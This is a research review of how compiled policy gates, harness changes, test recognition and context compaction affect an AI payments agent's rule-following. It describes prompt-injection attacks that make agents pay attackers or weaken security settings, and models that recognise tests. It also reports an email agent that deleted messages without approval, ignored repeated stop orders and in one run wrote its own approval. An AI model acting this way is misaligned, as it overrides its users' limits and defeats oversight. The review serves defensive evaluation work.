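τ²-bench supplies most of the evidence. Its tasks cover an airline, a retailer and a phone company, and its scores depend mainly on the final state of the database. VeriGuard's main test is Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in several ways, including through instructions hidden in the results of their tools. In the table below, each baseline is the same agent without the system, and task success is for a single attempt.

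| System and test | Violations or attacks, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of state-changing calls | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of state-changing calls | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench airline | Not in the main results | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench retail | Not in the main results | 86.3% → 87.4% |
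| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% → 0% of attacks succeed | 42.1% → 63.3% |
| PolicyGuide, τ²-bench airline | 20.0% → 8.7% of attacks succeed (20 separate tasks) | 64.0% → 77.5% |
| PolicyGuide, τ²-bench retail | Not in the main results | 80.0% → 80.9% |
| PolicyGuide, τ²-bench telecom | 64.6% → 36.6% of successful runs miss or misorder a step (40 tasks) | 38.4% → 86.6% |

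Readers can't rank the systems from these rows, because the tests used different models and measured different kinds of failure. NOMOS ran with a small Gemma model, PolicyGuide ran with GPT 5.4, and FORGE's results are averaged over three commercial models.

The NOMOS figures are the most direct evidence on violations, because Yu and colleagues scored them with a separate set of hand-written rules rather than the rules the gate enforced. In the airline tests, violations per conversation fell from 0.94 to 0.01, partly because the agent did less. The gate refused 226 attempted changes, and the agent completed 116 changes instead of 353. In the retail tests, violations per conversation fell from 0.41 to 0.09, while the agent stayed about as active as before.

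The baseline depends on how the confirmation clause is read. If one "yes" covers a whole batch of announced changes, the airline violation rate starts at 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and still ends at 2.6%. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the scoring rules on only about half of 160 sampled calls, which is no better than chance. Of the 77 disagreements Yu and colleagues traced over clauses that the scoring rules cover, 43 concerned what counts as confirmation and 30 were factual errors by the outside model. The reduction looks real under either reading, but the violation rate for an ambiguous rule depends partly on how the rule is interpreted.

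Without FORGE, the agents in a multi-agent drug-safety system made 40 unauthorised requests to a US government database over 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. In a smaller test, a prompt forbidding the agent to leak data failed to stop it in any of five runs, while FORGE's rules prevented leaks in all five.

Miculicich and colleagues found that VeriGuard and a simpler defence both reduced successful attacks to zero. In the simpler defence, a language model judged each action against the policy, with no compiled code. Task success was 40.2% with the simple judge and 63.3% with VeriGuard. They also report that successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification, so the experiment cannot show how much the proof contributed to security.

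### When gates help the agent finish its task

*Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) tests a simple form of the idea with four deterministic gates written by hand. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the gates raised GPT-4o mini's single-attempt success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Blocking an agent's actions can help it succeed on the benchmark's airline tasks. An ineligible cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which counts as failure, but if a gate stops the cancellation, the agent can still recover. FORGE's results fit this explanation. It blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and single-attempt success in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points. Those 33 combinations account for nearly all of the average gain of 6.8 points.

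A gate therefore helps little when the agent rarely breaks a rule. With FORGE, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The choice of test tasks matters for the same reason. Yu and colleagues quote a rise from 58% to 98% for FORGE on six selected tasks, a much larger gain than on the full set.

Preventing violations also does not raise the success rate when the benchmark does not penalise them. In retail, 52 of the 239 successful runs without NOMOS contained an unpenalised violation, typically a second change made after a single "yes". With the gate, 11 of 229 successful runs did. The share of all runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although the ordinary success rate fell slightly. That gain almost disappears under the lenient reading of confirmation.

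Some checks block forbidden actions but also keep the agent from completing permitted ones. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which generates checking code from a policy, on the airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where it should refuse, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change. As a result, its overall success rate was lower than the unguarded agent's.

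How a system responds to a rule violation affects both security and task success. In Miculicich and colleagues' tests, ending the whole task at the first violation stopped every attack but also prevented every legitimate task from being completed. Blocking only the offending tool call gave 44.6% task success, and also telling the agent which rule it had broken raised this to 63.3%. Explaining the violation without blocking the call let 11.9% of attacks through.

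A gate on tool calls has little effect when the required steps are not tool calls. Telecom support follows a sequence of diagnosis, instruction and verification, much of it in conversation. PolicyGuard, an earlier system that has a language model check only account-changing calls, raised telecom success from 38.4% to 40.6%, while PolicyGuide reached 86.6%. On a 40-task subset of retail, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0% when it had to follow PolicyGuide's graph by itself, without an outside verifier.

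The checks reduce success on legitimate tasks most when those tasks resemble attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in data the agent reads, includes a set of tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. These tasks often require the agent to message people or open links that it found by reading. NOMOS allowed only targets that the user had named, which stopped every attack but cut success on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where users usually name the payee or have paid it before, success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The payments agent is closer to the banking case if its supplier list is complete, but an agent that has to pay new suppliers using the details on their invoices is closer to the Slack case.

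### Translation errors that survive the checks

NOMOS's structural tests can show that a rule is able to work, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. The phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced the opposite rule, which blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, and this rule passed every structural test.

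Yu and colleagues caught the faulty rule by replaying it over recordings of the unguarded agent. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. This test is useful and easy to run, but it flags only rules that refuse at least 90% of such calls, so it misses rules that are only occasionally wrong. It also needs recordings, which a new host does not have at first.

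One smaller error got through. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets customers pay for a better cabin on the same flights, and the compiled rule blocked both. The hand-written scoring rules contained the same mistake, so they counted the permitted upgrades as violations. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they had another model review individual refusals. Two translations of a policy can agree and still be wrong, especially when both are based on the same misleading sentence.

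A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong refusal, because nothing happens when the rule should have applied. NOMOS's compiler extracted rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Of the 40 retail violations that still occurred with the gate in place, 21 involved two clauses the compiler had never encoded. FORGE's coverage check targets this kind of gap.

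A formal proof does not prevent a misread rule from being enforced either. If VeriGuard's model read "more than $500" as a daily total, it could write a function and a contract that both used daily totals, and the verifier would correctly report that they matched. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the proof depends on a person confirming that the contract expresses what the user meant.

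### Inputs that a model supplies

A correct rule can still receive wrong inputs. VeriGuard's compiled function is ordinary code, but a language model reads the agent's text at runtime and fills in the function's inputs. In the payments example, the code would always compare the amount with 500 correctly, but a model would decide what the amount was and whether the conversation contained an approval.

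An example in Miculicich and colleagues' prompt shows the risk. The agent has to email two people, but the text gives an address for one and only a name for the other. The expected output still includes a full email address for both. If the policy allows email only to company addresses, the gate would then approve or reject an address that the model had guessed.

NOMOS avoids this by taking facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from the agent's assertions. As a result, some of its conditions are crude. The banking gate checks whether a user requested a change by looking in the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay", or for an instruction to act on a document. A match shows that the user asked for something, but not that they requested the specific change the agent is attempting.

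FORGE lets the rule's author choose whether a check uses a language model. In one deployment, a model judges whether a reply reveals why someone is unavailable, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a miss would be a breach of privacy. Another rule in the same deployment checks the event record for a vice-president's approval without using a model. The $500 rule can also be checked without a model if the payment tool has a numeric amount field and managers record approvals in a system the gate can read. If an exported agent is moved to a host where managers approve payments by email, somebody has to build such a system or have a model read the emails.

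### Written rules that omit what their author wanted

Even a faithful compiler enforces the mistakes in the original document. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the specified policy (what is written) from the required policy (what the organisation wants). The payments agent's rule specifies approval for every payment above $500. If the manager never meant it to apply to the monthly rent, a perfect translation will still hold the rent for approval every month.

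Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in τ²-bench:

- A list of examples reads as if it were complete. The airline's insurance clause mentions health and weather, but the expected answers accept other unforeseen reasons.
- A rule omits an exception. The retailer allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, which leaves a customer with a broken chair unable to get the same chair.
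- A rule links two unrelated conditions. The airline compensates customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel, although the expected answers compensate them whether or not they want to change anything.

They then wrote 30 new tasks around these gaps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 66% of the original airline tasks but 1% of the new ones, where it could do the work but followed the wrong rule.

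PolicyBank tries to repair the rules during testing. After each task, a developer says whether the agent succeeded and what it should have done, and a separate model revises a stored interpretation of the policy. Success on the new airline tasks rose to 74%, against 90% when people wrote the clarification themselves. With only a pass or fail signal, success reached 31%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the explanations of someone who knew what the organisation wanted, and that person usually doesn't move with the agent to a new host.

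Repairs can also go too far. After one correction to the insurance clause, the agent began allowing voluntary cancellations that it should have refused, and the model narrowed the rule only after a later task exposed the error. A payments agent with a similar error could send money before anyone noticed. It seems safer to make such repairs before release and then compile the corrected rules.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this evidence. The gaps come from known discrepancies between the benchmark's policies and its answer key, which would normally count as errors in the answer key. Treating the answer key as the organisation's true wishes is a reasonable way to test adaptation, but it doesn't show how often real company policies have such gaps.

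Security rules can be incomplete too. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for its banking tasks. The policy allows payments to anyone named by the user or already in the account's transaction history. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the attacker's instructions by sending money to someone in the history, which the policy permits. Yu and colleagues also point out that an attacker might enter the history by sending the victim a small payment. The payments agent's "known supplier" rule has the same weakness if "known" means that the supplier's name appears in past transactions.

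### Compiling before release or at the first turn

The systems above compile a policy once, before the agent runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an in-car assistant that receives the policy and the list of available tools at the start of a conversation and compiles the policy at the first turn, using a language model to translate it.

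One of the car's rules requires the agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The compiler finds a tool that reads window positions and another that moves windows, then writes a check using those tools' argument names. If the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear ones 0% and 10%, the check returns two ready-made commands to close the front windows. The check first simulates the agent's proposed actions, so it also requires the windows to be closed if the agent plans to open them and turn on the air conditioning.

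On 30 hidden tasks, the number Claude Opus 4.8 solved in all three attempts rose from 15 to 16, and the number it solved at least once rose from 20 to 24. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens (units of text a model processes), up from 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, up from 3.2. The comparison covers the whole harness, including 25 other checks and a model that reviews doubtful findings, so it does not isolate the effect of compiling at the first turn.

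Compiling before release gives people time to read the rules, test them and replay old transcripts. Its weakness is that the rules refer to the tools in the environment where they were written. In two of AgentDojo's task sets, a NOMOS rule checked for a field called `recipient`, but the email tool's field was called `recipients`, so the rule never applied. In the Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all because of similar mismatches. Comparing field names at compile time and broadening the affected rule stopped these attacks, but also accounted for much of the drop in legitimate Slack tasks completed, from 57.1% to 14.3%. NOMOS repeats most of its structural tests whenever a gate loads a rule file, but it does not compare field names again. If a new host's payment tool used `payee` instead of `recipient`, reloading the rules would not reveal the mismatch.

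Compiling at the first turn solves the naming problem, because the compiler has access to the host's own tools. But nobody reviews the rules before they take effect. When Bouchekir and colleagues' compiler cannot validate a required action's arguments, it drops the executable part and keeps the rule as advice. This avoids invalid calls, but an unusual payment tool could reduce the $500 limit to advice without anyone at the host being told. The compiler also stores its results under a fingerprint of the policy text alone, so if the host replaced a tool without changing the policy, the old rules could stay in use.

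Compiled rules can also vary by chance from one run to the next. Yu and colleagues compiled one travel policy twice with the same model and got different rules for creating calendar events. One version let through an attacker's event that the other would have refused.

Matching field names is not enough in either case. Suppose the designers' payment tool counted in cents, so a $500 limit was compiled as 50,000, and the new host's tool uses the same field name but counts in dollars. The gate would then allow payments of up to $50,000 without approval. A compiler that reads the new tool's description might detect the change of unit, but a structural test would not.

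It would be sensible to combine the two methods. The designers would compile and review the rules before release, then send the host the compiled rules, the original sentences, and a few test cases, such as payments of $499, $500 and $501 with and without approval. The host would bind the rules to its own tools, run the cases against a dummy account, and not start the agent if any rule failed to bind.

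None of these experiments moved a compiled rule set to a host with different tools. The evidence on changing the model is better. Yu and colleagues reused their ten airline rules with Llama 3.3 70B, and violations fell from 86.9% of state-changing calls to 7.1%, though the agent completed only 28 such calls in 250 runs. Kang and colleagues reused their airline graph with two other models. The rate of success on all four attempts rose from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 68% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

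## Experiments that move a tested model into a different harness

An exported agent often keeps its model but receives a new harness, so its designers need to know whether safety results from the old setup still apply. The four-framework test of Agent Spec doesn't show this because it measured only task success. Two studies from 2026 provide closer evidence, since each ran the same models inside different software and scored their safety in every setup.

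### Six models, with and without scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct calls to a model with three scaffolds, or simple harnesses. None of them could act on an outside system.

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calls to small local tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
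- In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, producing 60,112 scored answers. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions. Gringras registered the main hypotheses beforehand, along with a margin of ±2 percentage points within which a scaffold's effect would count as negligible.

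With direct calls, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, which is within the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The small multi-agent figure is an average that includes a large change on BBQ. Some BBQ passages leave out the information needed to answer the question, so the correct answer is that it cannot be determined. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on these passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain the answer. Gains on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test offset much of this loss in the average.

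A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were responsible. It kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the prompts asked the model to check for bias. With the mildest prompts, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its direct score. With the most aggressive prompts, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Similarly, if a payments agent's new harness added a reviewer told to look for fraud, the reviewer might hold up plainly valid invoices.

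### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. When a model split one of these questions, it usually wrote sub-questions without the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found recognisable options in 75 of the original inputs, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call received the full question again, but its answer had to rely on work that the workers had usually done without the options.

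To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop but not all of it, and the note may also have contributed to the recovery.

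The format of a question can change results substantially even when no scaffold splits the question. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, they resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form but behind it by 60.0% to 75.0% in open-ended form. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

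The 7.3-point drop is thus partly a change in what the test measures. A payments agent doesn't answer multiple-choice questions, so the figure doesn't predict how many improper payments it would make under map-reduce. The mechanism could still change the agent's actual behaviour, however. Suppose a new harness splits "pay this $900 invoice" into finding the bank details and sending the money. If the worker that sends the money never receives the sentence about approval, the agent will break the rule for a reason that no test in the old harness could have revealed.

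Different designs lose different information. In the traced map-reduce runs, key words from the system prompt reached every worker, so a rule written there would probably have reached them too. In a small pilot of another design, the Recursive Language Model, none of DeepSeek's inner calls received the original system prompt, though about 88% kept the answer options.

### Opposite changes behind the same average

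The effect of map-reduce also varied greatly between models.

| Model | Map-reduce, all benchmarks (points) | Resisted sycophancy, direct → map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% → 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% → 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% → 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% → 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | No valid data | |
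| Llama 4 | +0.9 | 11.0% → 29.8% | +18.8 |

(The Gemini sycophancy data are missing because the provider had served an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras discarded the 2,000 records.)

Under map-reduce, Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less on the same questions, but the pooled change was only +0.4 points. A company that relied on this average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy, which is wrong for both models.

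Looking for an explanation afterwards, Gringras found that Opus mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions included such details and 46.0% of the time when they did not. Perhaps splitting the question removes the opinion that Llama 4 would otherwise echo, while Opus repeats it in its sub-questions. These figures show only an association, because each model's own output determined which group an item fell into.

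Scaffold type can have a serious effect even though it explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Each outcome is a single pass or fail, and most of the variation in such data lies between individual questions and answers. A rough calculation from the four pooled safety rates gives a share of about 0.4%, yet one of the four arrangements produces an extra failure for every 14 questions. Opposite changes in different models also cancel out in the 0.5% figure. The benchmarks' larger share mostly reflects differences in their difficulty. Models asked directly passed 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions.

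The finding about individual models is more useful to a designer and supports Gringras's recommendation to test each combination of model and scaffold. The study also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval, from 0 to 0.879, is too wide to justify using such a score to approve a deployment.

The exact numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out. Second, the scaffolds were basic. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, this version of map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain framework, whose workers receive the original question, lowered it by 4. Knowing that a new host uses map-reduce is therefore not enough to predict the result.

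### Attacks on agents in three harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could make payments, send messages and deploy software, all in simulation. The benchmark, published in August, has 128 workflows. In each one, the agent's owner assigns an ordinary task over three messages, and an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent has to process, such as a setup guide, an email or an extension's description. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, even if it also completes the owner's task.

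Four models ran in three open-source harnesses, and two others, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran only in OpenClaw. Each of the 14 model-harness combinations went through every workflow three times. Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. The table gives the rates for the four models that ran in all three harnesses.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
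| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The model completed 92.9% of the owners' tasks in Nanobot and 95.3% in OpenClaw, so doing less work does not explain the lower attack success rate in Nanobot. In one case, the model released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot.

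Bai and colleagues conclude that safety rankings can change substantially between harnesses. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, and MiniMax M3 was the safest in Hermes and OpenClaw. However, Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in all three, though only barely in Hermes. A design-time comparison might therefore identify a poor choice of model, but it would be little help in predicting how often attacks would succeed after the model moved to another harness. No harness was best for every model. MiniMax M3 was safest in Hermes and the other models were safest in Nanobot, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse in Hermes than in OpenClaw.

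Which harness looks safer can depend on the measure. Bai and colleagues also counted runs in which the attacker's influence remained in memory, settings or other stored state. The payments agent, for example, might send no improper payment but add a fraudulent supplier to its stored list. For GLM-5.2, such lasting influence occurred in 18.8% of runs in Nanobot and 4.0% in Hermes, although Nanobot had looked safer on immediate attacks.

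The experiment doesn't show which features of the harnesses caused the differences. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where a message came from and who authorised it. The language model GPT-5.4 classified each attack as a success or failure, and its labels matched those from fixed rules in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. Misclassifications could affect close comparisons, such as Kimi against DeepSeek in Hermes, but they are unlikely to account for a 42-point gap.

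Attacks on configuration worked best in all three harnesses. In these workflows, the agent sets up connections, credentials and policies, and the attacker gets it to weaken a security setting as part of a job the owner authorised. A new host has to do the same work after an export, without the designers there to notice a wrong value. It would be prudent to have a person or ordinary software install the payments agent, rather than letting it install itself.

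### Portable files that hosts treat differently

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one type of task, which an agent can load when it needs them. Hosts may find, select or carry out a skill differently even when its files are identical, because tool names, permission systems and the text that hosts add all differ. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills that share a common layout so that several hosts can use them. They maintain the library themselves and state that its portability is "intended, not tested".

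In 25 of the 163 skills, the header contains fields meant for a particular host. The validator for the skill format accepts these fields, but the format's written specification does not provide for them, so another host may use them, ignore them or reject them. The library's contributor guide warns that a skill that fails an eligibility check can silently disappear from the agent's view, and that a field written in the wrong data format can silently switch off the access conditions it was meant to impose. About 100 other skills list the tools they expect to use. These lists are advisory, although they look like permission settings, and only some hosts honour them.

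Moving a model to a different harness could also change which instructions it reads. To save space, a host normally gives the model only a skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full instructions if they seem relevant. Suppose the designers put the $500 rule in a skill called "invoice payments". A model asked to "settle the account with our printer" might open that skill in one harness and not in another. Kassis and colleagues did not measure how often agents choose the right skill, so the size of this risk is unknown. Designers should not rely on the model's choice of skill to enforce a rule that must always apply.

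### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail to predict behaviour if the model can tell that it is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

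This is close to an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Some models may also have relied on superficial clues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 37 open models scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 once the format of a prompt no longer revealed its purpose.

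A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Searching an agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" will therefore miss many cases. Such phrases are still a warning when they appear frequently. Heidari and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

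The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model refused 63.3% of requests when it had spontaneously remarked on being tested and 36.3% when it had not. The requests may explain some of this gap, since crudely harmful requests look like tests and are also likely to be refused. Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

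Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in their original wording and in four framings that changed what the model was told but kept the request the same. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant change. One model, Qwen2-7B, complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

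In the last two figures, the models were at least as careful when told that the stakes were real as when told about a grader. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models behave well only when somebody is checking. But these prompts stated the situation openly, and a model that works out for itself that it is being tested may respond differently. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

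For design-time tests, the main difficulty is that the direction of the error is unknown. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it believes that a simulated action has no consequences. If the payments agent makes an unapproved $900 payment from a dummy account belonging to "Test Company Ltd", its designers cannot tell whether it would do the same with real money, and they face the same doubt if it asks for approval. They therefore can't correct the result by adding a safety margin to the measured rate.

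### What a design-time evaluation can predict

A pre-release test gives reasonable evidence about the same model, prompts, tools and harness on similar inputs. If the harness changes, designers should treat the old score as evidence about a related system. A team that tested GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and then moved it to OpenClaw would have expected about one in eight attacks to succeed, but more than half would have succeeded.

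Test results for a policy gate should be more likely than those for a model to still apply in a different harness, provided that the host installs the gate correctly and every payment passes through it. When the host sends test payments straight to the gate, no model is involved that could recognize the test and affect the result.

The host can also check whether the rules reach the model calls that need them. Gringras recommends that auditors measure how many safety-critical instructions reach the final worker calls. For the payments agent, the host could record the text of every model call during some trial invoices and search for the approval rule. If the rule is missing from the call that sends the money, the host has found a fault before the agent has broken any rule. The model may still ignore a rule it receives, so the host also needs to test the model's behaviour.

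Testing behaviour on the new host takes more work. If the agent handles 300 trial invoices without a violation, there is about 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean result only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Copies of past invoices would be better than invented ones because they cover more of the odd cases and give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. Li and colleagues also recommend measuring how easily the model recognises a test and reporting the figure next to the safety results.

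If the designers send these trial cases with the agent, the host should store them where the agent cannot read them. Otherwise the agent may identify which invoices are trials, which would make the results much harder to interpret.

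## Experiments on rules lost or outdated during a long run

Compaction can remove the approval rule from an agent's context later in a real run, even if the host confirmed that the rule reached every model call during the trial invoices. When a manager changes a rule, the old version can also stay in the context, and the agent may keep following it. Several groups published controlled experiments on these problems in 2026.

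### How compaction removes a rule

In most harnesses, compaction works like this:

1. After each turn, the harness counts the tokens in the agent's context.
2. When the count passes a threshold, the harness sends the history to a language model, usually the one running the agent, and asks for a summary.
3. The harness discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
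4. The agent resumes work, and the harness repeats the process each time the context fills up.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold for compaction at 90–95% of the maximum context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that were on average 182 times shorter.

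A summary of the payments agent's morning might state that it has paid 31 of 48 invoices and that a $900 printing bill comes next. The agent needs those facts to continue. If the summary left out the manager's instruction to pay "nothing above $500 without me", the agent could still continue, but it would break the rule by paying the printing bill. Salle and colleagues suspect that rules disappear because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, whether or not it will continue correctly. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that an ordinary summariser has no signal for which sentences are safety rules, so it shortens them as much as the text around them.

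### An agent that deleted emails without approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Screenshots show her ordering it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands.

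Yue attributes the agent's behavior to compaction, but that may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also would not explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop.

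Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and almost the same request. The harness compacted the context once with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted runs five times with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

The agent deleted no emails before compaction but did so in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it had not (37%). OpenClaw's prompt already asks the summariser for a section on the user's constraints and preferences, so asking it to keep such instructions was not enough.

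When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is the fairest comparison in the experiment because both groups started from the same summaries and mailboxes. There were only 20 different summaries, however, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 100 independent runs. The remaining 13 failures happened even though the instruction was in the agent's context. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A policy gate on the delete tool would have blocked both deletions.

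### Violation rates before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same effect across seven models and nine tasks, in 1,323 runs. Each run begins with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work, and ends with a request whose obvious answer breaks the rule. Software then checks the agent's final tool call. Five of the rules are arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The other four are safety norms that many models follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

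When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it in any run. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. When Chen never stated the rule, the rate was 47%, so compaction removed roughly two thirds of the rule's protective effect.

The violation rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points for company policies and 6 for safety norms. The rise was smaller for safety norms because training still restrains the models when a norm is missing from the summary. The $500 limit is a company policy, and violations of Chen's closest equivalent, the $100 purchase limit, rose by 43 points. A designer who tested only whether the payments agent still refuses obviously harmful requests after compaction would miss most of the problem.

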